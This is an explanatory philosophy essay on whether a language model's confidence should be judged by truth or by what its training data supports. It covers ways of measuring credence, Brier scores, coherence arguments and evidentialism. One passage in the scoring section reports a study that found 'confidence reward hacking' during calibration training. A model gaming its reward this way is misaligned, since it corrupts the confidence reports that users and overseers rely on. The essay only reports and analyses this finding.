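# Should a language model's beliefs be judged by truth or by what its training data supports?

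## What is a language model's credence?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about medicine, law and history, and often cannot easily check the answers. How confident a model is, and whether it should be that confident, therefore matters in practice. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a claim a *credence* and place it on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A forecaster who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain.

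Unlike a weather forecaster, who can look out of the window, a language model mostly has text to go on, and other people selected that text, wrote it or, in some cases, tampered with it. A model can therefore follow its data well and still have a high credence in a false claim. One could judge that credence by whether the claim is true, by how well the model followed its data, or by how often the process that produced the credence yields true beliefs. All three methods require that the model has credences and that someone can find out what they are. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute both assumptions.

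### How text becomes an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs an estimated probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During *pretraining*, developers run the model over a vast collection of text. At each point, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that followed, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that this token would get a slightly higher probability next time. To predict well, a model has to give "Louisiana" a high probability after "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). The model learns a great deal of factual knowledge this way, because so many facts appear somewhere as the next word of a sentence.

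Training gives a language model a disposition to continue text in particular ways, rather than a store of documents to consult, and repetition strengthens that disposition. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training data and the probability that the model recalls it correctly. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small open model, which was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than fifty training documents as on questions whose answers appeared in one to five.

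Pretraining is only the first stage of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the full sequence. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which gave it most of its knowledge, and then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. In *post-training*, the model then acted in settings such as a search engine or a software sandbox, and an automatic verifier scored the results. The team also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, so some of the text used to train a current model is machine-written. *Fine-tuning* is the general term for further training on a smaller body of chosen material. Commercial developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, as Anthropic explains in its system card for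 Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5 and warns that its models may lack information about later events. The *prompt* is the text the model is given when it answers, including the user's question, any instructions from the developer, and any documents pasted in or fetched by a search tool. Changing the prompt can change the answer without changing the model's weights.

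### Three ways to read off a credence

The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask for it. If a user asks "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and the model answers "75%", its *stated confidence* is 0.75. A researcher can instead pose the claim as a true-or-false question and look up the probability that the model assigns to the token "True", which is an *answer probability*. If the developer hides these probabilities, the researcher can estimate them roughly by asking the question a hundred times and counting how often the model answers "True".

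The third method uses a *probe*, a small classifier meant to detect from the model's internal activations, rather than its output, whether the model treats a sentence as true. To build one, a researcher feeds the model many sentences already labelled true or false, records the activations each sentence produces, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim she is considering.

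These methods often disagree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in 30 open models and found an average correlation across individual questions of only 0.135. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions often stated higher confidence than their untuned counterparts, and their stated confidence was a worse guide to how often they were right. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) added a probe trained to predict whether the model's sampled answers would agree with each other. Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the other two signals (0.086), which agreed moderately with each other in most of the tests. Stated confidence also changed with the question format. When asked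 for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. When offered the same questions with a penalty for wrong answers and the option to pass, they passed on 26.8% of the ones they had rated 90 or more.

Stated confidence correlates only weakly with token probabilities, which counts against the hypothesis that it simply puts those probabilities into words. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts that hypothesis with another, that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that stated confidence and confidence based on answer probabilities both reflect one richer internal signal, but each loses some of its information. Activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variance in stated confidence and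 58% of the variance in confidence based on answer probabilities. It is still unsettled which measure is better, partly because, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows, the result can change with how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

More capable models look much more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the culprit in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single number per case, which they used to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time.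 In the best of these models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of that predictive performance. Weak models did much worse.

This does not overturn the earlier results. Ghosh and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, so capability may explain much of the gap. The tasks also differ (uncertain events described in the prompt versus confidence in the model's own answer). A strong model's stated probability seems to be a decent guide to how that model will decide, but Smolin and Wilder compared outputs only with other outputs, never with activations, so their results don't show whether that probability matches anything inside the model.

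Probes, which examine a model's internal states, can also be unreliable. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter model from Meta and got 81 to 83% accuracy on scientific statements, a topic the probes had not seen in training. They then tested similar probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, which is below chance. Adding the original scientific statements and a batch of negated sentences about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to 53 to 60%. The probes had evidently learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

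Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model itself believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever his uncle, who is always wrong, says. The forecasts are good and are based entirely on the uncle's opinions, but they don't match what the uncle believes.

### Is there anything to measure?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, separate three claims that are easy to run together.

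They first argue that scientists who attribute credences to models mean it literally. The attributions are about Fincher and his films, not which word follows which, so they aren't shorthand for token probabilities. Nor are the attributions just labels for useful numbers extracted from a model. Researchers who want honest models distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person, whose claims held at 0.8 turn out true about 80% of the time. That distinction makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own to report. This seems right as an account of what the scientists mean, though they could be wrong that models have credences.

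They next claim that such credences plausibly exist, although the evidence so far is inconclusive. Credences would explain how a model can navigate a simulated environment with text commands, but statistical patterns in language might explain that too. Probes that beat chance show that a model's activations carry information about truth, but not that the state carrying it is a belief. A probe would work just as well if the model had desires whose strength happened to track the truth.

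The last claim is the most troubling for anyone who wants to assess credences. Even if models have them, the usual measurements may fail to track them. Keeling and Street have in mind stated confidence, repeated sampling and answer probabilities. A stated confidence is one draw from a lottery over possible replies. The odds in that lottery depend on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. If the network gives token *k* a raw score $x_k$, its probability at temperature *T* is

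$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose a model answers a question about *Fight Club*, and at temperature 1 it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2. At temperature 0.5 it gives "Yes" 0.94, and at temperature 2 it gives 0.67. Presumably changing the temperature doesn't change the model's opinion of the film, so it is unclear which probability is its credence. Keeling and Street grant that using temperature 1 fixes this problem, because it is the usual value in training and so isn't an arbitrary choice.

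They find it harder to get from tokens to propositions. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the claim, so one should add their probabilities together. Some probability also goes to irrelevant words, so one might divide by the total for all affirming and denying words:

$$\text{credence} = \frac{P(\text{affirming words})}{P(\text{affirming words}) + P(\text{denying words})}$$

If a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", the 12% is the probability of a word that itself expresses a probability, and there is no obvious way to combine the two. Rewording the question also changes the numbers. Smolin and Wilder's method partly answers this objection by treating every answer as a noisy sign of an underlying credence, without identifying the credence with any one of them. But Keeling and Street are asking about a mental state that helps cause the model's behaviour, and a number that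 predicts behaviour need not be such a state.

Sceptics think the search for a language model's credence is misconceived. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines a chatbot that correctly answers a question by saying that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He argues that the bare model has only estimated which words are likely to follow the question. One can say that it contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks an encyclopedia believes anything. He adds that the model cannot check its words against the world. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that text generation is a random walk through likely continuations, with no difference in kind within the model between true and false ones. In their view, scaling up the model does not change this.

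Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the argument confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make it. Likewise, a system trained only to predict text may track the truth because doing so helps it predict. They acknowledge that this shows only a possibility, that whether models work this way is largely an empirical question, and that in some environments tracking the truth does not help. A popular error is probably one such case, because a model predicts text better by repeating the error where most writers do.

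The evidence since then favours a middle position. Probes that reach 80% on affirmative sentences are evidence against the idea that truth makes no internal difference, although their collapse on negations leaves that idea open. Shanahan's point about access to the world is also somewhat weaker now. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he never meant to deny on metaphysical grounds that models could have beliefs. He was concerned with when the word is apt, and he thinks it becomes more apt as systems gain senses, tools and the ability to act. By that standard, it is somewhat more apt for models that train with search engines and sandboxes, as K2-Horizon did.

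We can ask which standard should govern a model's credences without refuting sceptics who doubt that models have beliefs, as long as the model has states that play enough of the role of belief to be worth assessing. Herrmann and Levinstein offer four conditions for such an internal state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use by the model in producing its output. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to use the word "belief". Such a sceptic can read "credence" as the number that best predicts what the model will say and do, and most of the argument about standards still applies.

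Speaking of a model's beliefs at all already assumes part of that argument. In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder sees no way to attribute beliefs without some norm for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires can rationalise any behaviour. An interpreter who ignored the model's information altogether would therefore have trouble saying what its credences were, though this doesn't mean that every credence has to be reasonable.

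A credence belongs to a model together with a prompt, rather than to the weights alone. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about a case several times, then asked for a probability each time. About half the variation in the answers depended on the preceding reasoning.

### The bridge that opened in 1979

Suppose that a model's training data contains exactly three documents about the opening of a certain bridge. All three give the year as 1974. They are wrong: the bridge opened in 1979. A user asks for the year, with nothing else in the prompt, and the model answers 1974 with a fairly high credence. (Three documents would fall in the rarest band of the *NanoKnow* study, so a real model might well have learned nothing from them. Assume that this one did.)

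The *truth standard* judges a credence by how close it is to the facts. By this standard the model does badly, and it would do worse if it were more confident. Scoring rules measure how much worse. The *evidence standard* judges a credence by how well it matches what the believer's evidence supports, and philosophers also call a credence that meets this standard *reasonable*. By this standard the model does well, because three documents agree, nothing in its data contradicts them, and it can't inspect the bridge itself. Exactly how much confidence the documents warrant depends on several things, including whether their writers copied from one another. They presumably don't warrant certainty, so a model that was certain of 1974 would fail both standards.

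A second model, trained on the same three documents, might answer 1979 with high confidence because of some quirk in its training. It ranks above the first model by the truth standard but below it by the evidence standard, since nothing it has learned favours 1979 over 1974. If the user then pastes the official record of the 1979 opening into the prompt, the evidence changes, and a model that still answers 1974 is no longer following the evidence it was given.

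## What speaks for judging credences by truth?

The simplest argument for the truth standard, and a decent one, is that people mostly consult language models to find out about the world, and a model whose credences are close to the facts serves that purpose. Someone who wants to know when the bridge opened is better off asking the model that correctly answers 1979, even if a quirk of training produced that answer.

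### Scoring a credence

To apply the standard, one has to measure how far a credence lies from the truth. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the credence *c* and the claim's truth value *v*:

$$B = (c - v)^2$$

Here *v* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. If the first model has a credence of 0.8 in the false claim that the bridge opened in 1974, it scores 0.64. At 0.95 it would score about 0.90, and at 0.5 it would score 0.25. A model's score on several claims is the sum or average of its scores on each.

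Squaring the gap may look arbitrary, but it means that honest reports get the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain. If she reports 0.7, she will score 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 to sound more decisive, she expects 0.25, and if she claims to be certain she expects 0.30. Hedging down to 0.5 also gives her 0.25. In general, someone with credence *p* who reports *x* expects a score of

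$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2$$

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when she reports her real credence. A scoring rule with this property is *strictly proper*. The unsquared gap is not strictly proper. Our forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting honestly and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would do best to exaggerate.

Researchers can use a proper rule to get honest credences out of people, by paying them according to their scores. Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out in 2024 that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Developers do have something similar, however. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right encourages the model to guess when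 it is unsure, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore has the model state a confidence *q* along with its answer, and subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness:

$$R = v - (q - v)^2$$

When a model is rewarded for correctness minus a Brier penalty, its best policy is to give the most likely answer and state its probability. An answer with probability *p* of being right, stated with confidence *p*, earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36, and one with a 90% chance earns 0.81. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, has a perfect Brier score but earns nothing, so the reward does not favor deliberate errors.

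*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), however, studied a wider family of such rewards and found "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets. Reward hacking means collecting a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Training a model also differs from paying a person, because payment gives her a reason to reveal a credence she already has, whereas training changes the model until its reports score well. The resulting reports may be very useful without revealing what the model's credence was before training.

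### Accuracy and calibration

Philosophers call a credence accurate when it is close to the truth value. In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of answers that are right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the word in this second sense and treats accuracy and calibration as distinct goals that the Brier score can combine. A perfectly calibrated model can still be very inaccurate in either sense.

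If five of ten claims are true, a model that gives each a credence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half the claims it holds at 0.5 are true. But its credences don't distinguish the true claims from the false ones, and its average Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. A better-informed model gives 0.8 to five of the claims, four of them true, and 0.2 to the other five, one of them true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.16. A third model gives 0.9 to all five true claims and 0.1 to all five false ones. It is less well calibrated, because every claim it held at 0.9 was true and it should have been more confident, yet it scores 0.01, far better than the other two.

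So a developer who reports only that a model is well calibrated leaves out most of what a user wants to know. Calibration also can't settle the dispute about the bridge, because that dispute is about a single credence and calibration is a property of many credences together.

### Why incoherent credences lose

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used measures of accuracy to defend a norm that isn't defined in terms of truth, namely that credences should be *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. A person whose credence is 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails violates those laws, because the two should add up to 1. Joyce argued that some coherent pair of credences would be more accurate than hers however the coin lands.

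If it lands heads, her total Brier score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.45. If it lands tails, it is 0.65. If she had lowered each credence by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, she would have scored 0.405 on heads and 0.605 on tails, which is better in both cases. Her two credences can be plotted as a point in a square, with the two possible outcomes at opposite corners. The coherent credences form the diagonal between those corners, and moving from a point off the diagonal to the nearest point on it brings her closer to both corners.

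The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the strongest version of this result, which covers every continuous, strictly proper measure of accuracy and any finite set of claims. Every incoherent set of credences is *dominated*, meaning that some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are. No coherent set is dominated. If it is irrational to hold credences that are sure to be less accurate than some available alternative, then incoherence is irrational. The argument appeals to no value other than accuracy. The attempt to derive all the norms of belief in this way is called *accuracy-first epistemology*.

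This is a real advantage of the truth standard for anyone assessing a language model, because it gives them a test they can run without knowing the truth. Such a test seems to work in practice. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scored a range of forecasters on the consistency of their probabilities and, once the answers were known, on their Brier scores, and found a strong correlation between the two. Joyce's theorem doesn't predict this correlation. It shows only that each incoherent forecaster could have done better, so a slightly incoherent expert can still beat a perfectly coherent forecaster who knows little. A model with a credence of 0.99 in 1974 and 0.01 in every other year combined is coherent, so the theorem doesn't count against it.

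The theorem also assumes that the credences don't affect the facts. The Stanford entry describes a mind reader who controls whether a claim is true and rewards the incoherent state of having credence 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation. If you hold exactly those credences, he makes the claim true and your inaccuracy is 0.05. If you hold any others, he makes the claim true or false, whichever makes you less accurate, and the lowest inaccuracy you can get with coherent credences is 0.5. Joyce accepts that the incoherent state is the rational one here and restricts the argument to cases without such interference. That restriction seems reasonable, since very few of the facts people ask chatbots about depend on what the chatbot believes.

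### Accuracy against evidence

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson (2012) raise a more serious objection, which doesn't require a mind reader. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and your credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These credences are incoherent, so others dominate them. But under the Brier score, every dominating alternative has a credence in heads other than 0.7. (The coherent ones put it between about 0.53 and 0.57.) If your evidence is only about heads, your credences match it now, and moving to any dominating alternative would break the match. You can either stay dominated or ignore your evidence, and it isn't obvious that you should ignore it.

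The natural response is that evidence for a 0.7 chance of heads is also evidence for a 0.3 chance of tails, so credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails never matched the evidence. Pettigrew (2012), in *Roundtable on Coherence*, tentatively attributes a general version of this to Joyce: evidence always constrains a person's credences as a whole, never one at a time. Pettigrew isn't satisfied with this, or with the suggestion that evidence is always a claim learned with certainty, which he doubts is realistic. He prefers to apply the accuracy argument before you have any evidence, when nothing conflicts with the goal of accuracy, so your initial credences should be coherent. You should then update them by *conditionalization*, which means adopting the credence you previously had in each claim on the supposition that the new evidence is true. This plan minimises expected inaccuracy and never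 leads from coherent credences to incoherent ones, so someone who ends up at 0.7 and 0.6 can't justify those numbers.

The conflict therefore disappears for anyone who started coherently and updated well. This preserves the case for coherence, but a defender of the truth standard might also hope to show that following the evidence is itself a way of pursuing accuracy. Pettigrew argued for this in later work. He keeps accuracy as the only thing of value but changes the rule for choosing between credences, so that the two outcomes are weighted by their known chances. The credences 0.7 and 0.6 then have an expected Brier score of 0.51, where lower is better. The dominating pair, 0.55 and 0.45, gets 0.465, and the pair that respects the evidence, 0.7 and 0.3, gets 0.42, the best available score.

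Meacham, in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, replies that this takes evidence for granted. The score may measure only accuracy, but the rule that uses it requires you to defer to chances in the light of your evidence, and nobody has derived that requirement from the value of accuracy. To show that using an accuracy score doesn't make a rule's verdicts a product of the pursuit of truth, he imagines a rule that also uses the Brier score but selects the credences with the *worst* expected accuracy.

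Meacham does find one way around his objection, which is to define a person's evidence as whatever she is certain of. Her credences would then determine her evidence, so she would have no separate evidence to respect. But if a rock hits someone on the head and leaves her certain that unicorns exist, the existence of unicorns becomes part of her evidence. Likewise, any quirk of training that left a language model certain of 1979 would have given it evidence for 1979. This looks like a bad definition of evidence, and without it Meacham's objection stands. The accuracy programme gives a good argument that credences should be coherent, but it hasn't shown that the evidence standard reduces to the truth standard.

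### Does a language model aim at truth?

These arguments assume that credences are supposed to be accurate, which is hard to deny in the case of people. Truth makes a belief correct, and *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by comparing believing with imagining. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with my imagining merely because I am not. But if I believe it, my belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen.

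They argue that the internal states of a purely pretrained model have no such standard. Training adjusts those states to predict the next token of the training text, so they work properly when they help with that prediction. This holds even if the model builds an internal picture of the world. If a false but simple picture predicted the text best, a model that used it would be working as it should. On this view, a purely pretrained model that has absorbed "1974" from three documents has not malfunctioned. Its credences need not be coherent either. If the training text contradicts itself, the right response might be to have credences above 0.5 in both a claim and its negation.

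Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, being true becomes the function of the model's states, and Joyce's argument then applies to the model as it does to us. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera connected in the right way could have the same effect, and so could pretraining on text that someone selected because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because it doesn't give the states that function. They also acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, so a rater who had read the same three documents would reward the answer 1974.

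A state's role in training may not determine whether it should be judged by truth. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that evolution shaped humans for reproductive fitness, and that we track the truth in some domains as a by-product. If truth is merely a means for a pretrained model, one could say the same of us, yet few people conclude that human beliefs needn't be true. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that evolution gave perception the function of showing us how things are, while pretraining gives no part of a model that function. I'm not sure who is right, partly because they leave open exactly what a state needs for truth to be its standard.

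The condition for judging a model's credences by truth matters less in practice than it might seem, because nearly all the models people talk to have had further training, often with rewards for correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also makes accurate confidence an explicit target of training. Such models meet the condition about as well as any model could. But they have also learned from a great deal of inconsistent text, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that both standards, truth and support from the training data, apply to them at once. When such a model contradicts itself, it may be irrational or it may have learned its data well, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

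To separate the two, members of the group pretrained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text with a controlled amount of inconsistency. The model's probabilities tracked that amount. They think this result largely supports the view that norms of rationality have some effect on models, but a model that only learned its data would presumably show the same pattern.

### Playing Descartes's demon

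Herrmann and Levinstein adopt the truth standard for more practical reasons. Accuracy is one of their four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like, and they consider replacing it with reasonableness. They think reasonableness may be more appealing from a purely philosophical standpoint. René Descartes imagined a demon who deceived him about everything, and a developer, who controls a model's training data and prompts, could deceive the model in the same way. The model would end up with terrible beliefs even though it drew sensible inferences from everything it had seen.

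They still choose accuracy over reasonableness, for two reasons. Reasonableness is harder to test, because it is unclear which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the good text on the internet. It also explains less, because we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs lead to success.

The first reason is right about a model trained on real-world text, since anyone can look up the capital of France, but nobody can read 15 trillion tokens and work out how strongly they support each claim. But the test of accuracy also depends on judgements about evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein would test a model only on claims whose truth we know *and* about which the model should have true beliefs, given its training data. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by asking whether there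 are chairs in the room and leaves monetary policy for later. The second condition requires a rough judgement about what the model can reasonably be expected to believe. It excludes the bridge, since a model with three mistaken documents shouldn't be expected to know the year.

The same thing happens with their suggestion to include claims such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way" when testing calibration. A credence near 0.5 is plainly right, because the model has no evidence either way. Yet the claim is either true or false, so by the truth standard a credence of 0 or 1 would be better, though we don't know which.

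The second reason depends on what the model is trying to do. A model designing repairs for the bridge will do better if it knows the bridge's real age, but one predicting the next document about the bridge may do better with 1974, if later writers copy the mistake. True beliefs explain success at tasks in the world, which is the kind users care about. Even there, truth explains each success better than it explains the pattern. If a model gets a thousand dates right, we can explain why it will probably get the next one right too by saying that it picked up what reliable documents said, but not by saying that its beliefs were true.

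Herrmann and Levinstein want a way to find beliefs inside a model, and they describe their focus on true ones as a pragmatic starting point. Once a method reliably finds true beliefs, they hope to use it to detect false ones as well. They never claim that a false belief is thereby a bad response to the data. In the tradition they draw on, Donald Davidson held that an interpreter must take her subject to be mostly right, while David Lewis thought she should also ascribe the errors she would have made with the subject's evidence and training. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, Lewis's version is closer to the reasonableness standard they reject.

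They make one explicit exception, in a footnote. They say that a model trained on specially curated or synthetic data, as some are, might form beliefs that are not at all accurate, and that reasonableness might then be the more worthwhile test. This exception applies more widely now than it did in 2024, since the training text of a model like K2-Horizon includes trillions of synthetic tokens. It also weakens the point about testing, because developers know what is in documents they wrote themselves, even if they don't know what the internet says about the same subject.

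### Right for bad reasons

The truth standard ranks the bridge model with the lucky quirk above the one that followed its documents, and many people will feel that this is a mistake. Similarly, we don't usually praise a juror who reaches the correct verdict by tossing a coin.

Defenders of the truth standard can reply that an overconfident model may score well on a single claim by luck, but will do worse over many. If the evidence supports each of a hundred claims to degree 0.7, and seventy of them are true, a model that assigns 0.7 to every claim gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A model that is certain of every claim scores a perfect 0 on the seventy true ones but 1 on each of the others, for an average of 0.30. So a model should be judged by its record over many claims.

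This reply works for accidents, but not when the test set itself has a pattern. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that test claims have to be settled and uncontroversial, and that for such claims, truth correlates with other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners. A model that tracked popular Western opinion would do well on the test and fail wherever that opinion is wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probes had the same problem. They did well on sentences without negations, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that this accuracy didn't carry over to sentences with negations.

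Averaging also doesn't help when the data mislead systematically. Suppose the documents are wrong about all hundred claims, as they were about the bridge. A model that holds each claim at 0.7 scores 0.49 on average, while a model that perversely goes against its documents and holds each at 0.3 scores 0.09. The second model still scores better however many such claims we add.

One could use truth to judge how a belief was formed rather than the belief itself. In *The true, the good and the justified*, Gélineau (2025) defends a view on which a justified belief is one formed in a way that is conducive to truth. Wishful thinking is bad because it rarely leads to true beliefs, and weighing the evidence is good because it usually does. Critics such as Selim Berker object that, on this view, a patently irrational belief could count as justified if holding it led to enough true beliefs elsewhere.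 Gélineau answers that the objection assumes true beliefs should be maximised by trading one against another, as utilitarians do with welfare, and that his view doesn't require this. Still, he doesn't think the value of truth explains every norm of belief. He thinks some norms come from the proper working of the mechanisms that form and revise beliefs, and would hold however much or little truth is worth. The perverse model violates norms of that sort despite its excellent Brier score.

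## What speaks for judging credences by the evidence?

A model that goes against its documents seems to make a mistake even when the documents turn out to be wrong, and the evidence standard explains the mistake simply. The model had three documents supporting 1974 and none supporting any other year, yet it rejected 1974.

### Evidentialism

Philosophers call the best-known version of this idea *evidentialism*. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that an attitude towards a claim is justified for a person at a time exactly when it fits the evidence she has at that time. Someone who looks at a green lawn in daylight should believe that there is something green in front of her. Nobody has evidence about whether the number of ducks is even or odd, so everyone should suspend judgement. Feldman and Conee write mostly about belief, disbelief and suspension, but they add in a note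 that the more the evidence favours a claim, the stronger the belief that fits the evidence. A claim's *evidential support*, or *e*, is the credence that a given body of evidence warrants in it. The evidence standard measures how close a model's credence is to *e*.

One argument for this standard appeals to fairness. A believer can't step outside her evidence to compare it with the facts, so it seems we can only ask her to respond well to the evidence she has. This sounds even more plausible for a language model, which didn't choose its training documents. But the argument is weaker than it looks, and Feldman and Conee don't rely on it. They distinguish assessing a belief from assessing the believer. A paranoid man who can't help thinking that someone is spying on him may deserve no blame, but his belief is still unjustified. They also deny that a standard must be achievable, since a teacher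 can set a standard for an A that most students will never meet. If they are right, nobody can dismiss the truth standard as unfair because it counts a student's answer as wrong when her textbook misprinted the date.

A better argument starts from what someone who wants the truth should do. Roderick Chisholm proposed that we have a duty to try our best to believe the truths we consider and only those. Feldman and Conee point out that this is ambiguous. If trying one's best means trying in whatever way will in fact succeed, then a reckless person who adopts an unsupported belief and happens to be right has done her duty. If it means making the best use of what one has, the duty amounts to following the evidence, or very nearly. So a believer who aims at truth has no better policy available than fitting her evidence. The Brier score agrees: if her evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, she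 gets the best expected score by holding it at 0.8. (That is the best expected score *according to her evidence*, so Meacham's objection still applies.)

The evidence standard also helps locate the source of an error. When a model gives the wrong year, its developer needs to know whether to repair the documents or the training. The truth standard doesn't distinguish these cases, because the answer is false in both. The philosopher Levy similarly argues that people with bad beliefs are rational agents who respond appropriately to their evidence. If he is right about even some of them, lessons in reasoning won't help those people much, though more reliable reading material might.

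Critics object that evidentialism ignores how a person got her evidence. Hilary Kornblith imagines a headstrong young physicist, so absorbed in his success that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection, and concludes that his belief in his theory is no longer justified. Feldman and Conee reply that if the physicist didn't hear the objection, his evidence hasn't changed, so his belief is as justified as before, however unpleasant his character. This is easier to accept for a language model, because someone else gathered its evidence. A developer who carelessly collected three bad documents deserves criticism, but on this view the carelessness doesn't make the model's credence less justified.

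Kornblith gives another example, in which a man called Alfred has excellent evidence for a claim but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence. His belief fits his evidence, but something is wrong with his reason for holding it. Feldman and Conee call a belief *well-founded* if it is justified and the person bases it on evidence that supports it, without ignoring any evidence she has that would undermine that support. Models can plausibly resemble Alfred. Suppose an accident of training makes "1974" a model's usual answer to questions about bridges. Its answer fits the three documents, but it would have given the same answer if they had all said 1979, and we can't discover this by looking at the credence alone.

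Evidentialists have a harder time explaining why fitting the evidence should matter at all, given that it doesn't guarantee truth. Feldman and Conee reply that when evidence justifies a belief, the belief is "epistemically probable" to be true. They admit that no analysis of this kind of probability may tie it to truth as closely as one might have hoped. This leaves a gap in their reply, because epistemic probability seems to be just another name for evidential support.

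### The errors we would have made

Lewis's principle of interpretation also supports the evidence standard. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could settle what he believes, wants and means. Part of his answer is a principle of charity, by which we should interpret Karl as believing what he ought to believe. Since Karl's life may have led him into understandable errors, Lewis thinks it more charitable to attribute to him the errors we would have made with his evidence and training than simply to attribute our own beliefs to him. We should also not attribute to him any belief of ours that he has been given no reason to share.

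More precisely, he says there should be a single *inductive method*, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that would produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. An engineer who has seen the official record believes that the bridge opened in 1979, and a model that has seen only the three documents believes 1974. Trusting written sources that nothing contradicts could lead to both beliefs. It is much harder to find a sensible method that would lead the engineer to 1979 from her record and also lead a second model to 1979 from three documents that say 1974.

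Lewis's principle counts against a pure truth standard. If we have to consider a believer's evidence to work out what she believes, we have already used the evidence standard, at least roughly, before we can score her beliefs against the facts. But the principle is about which beliefs to attribute, so it doesn't prove that Karl's errors are justified.

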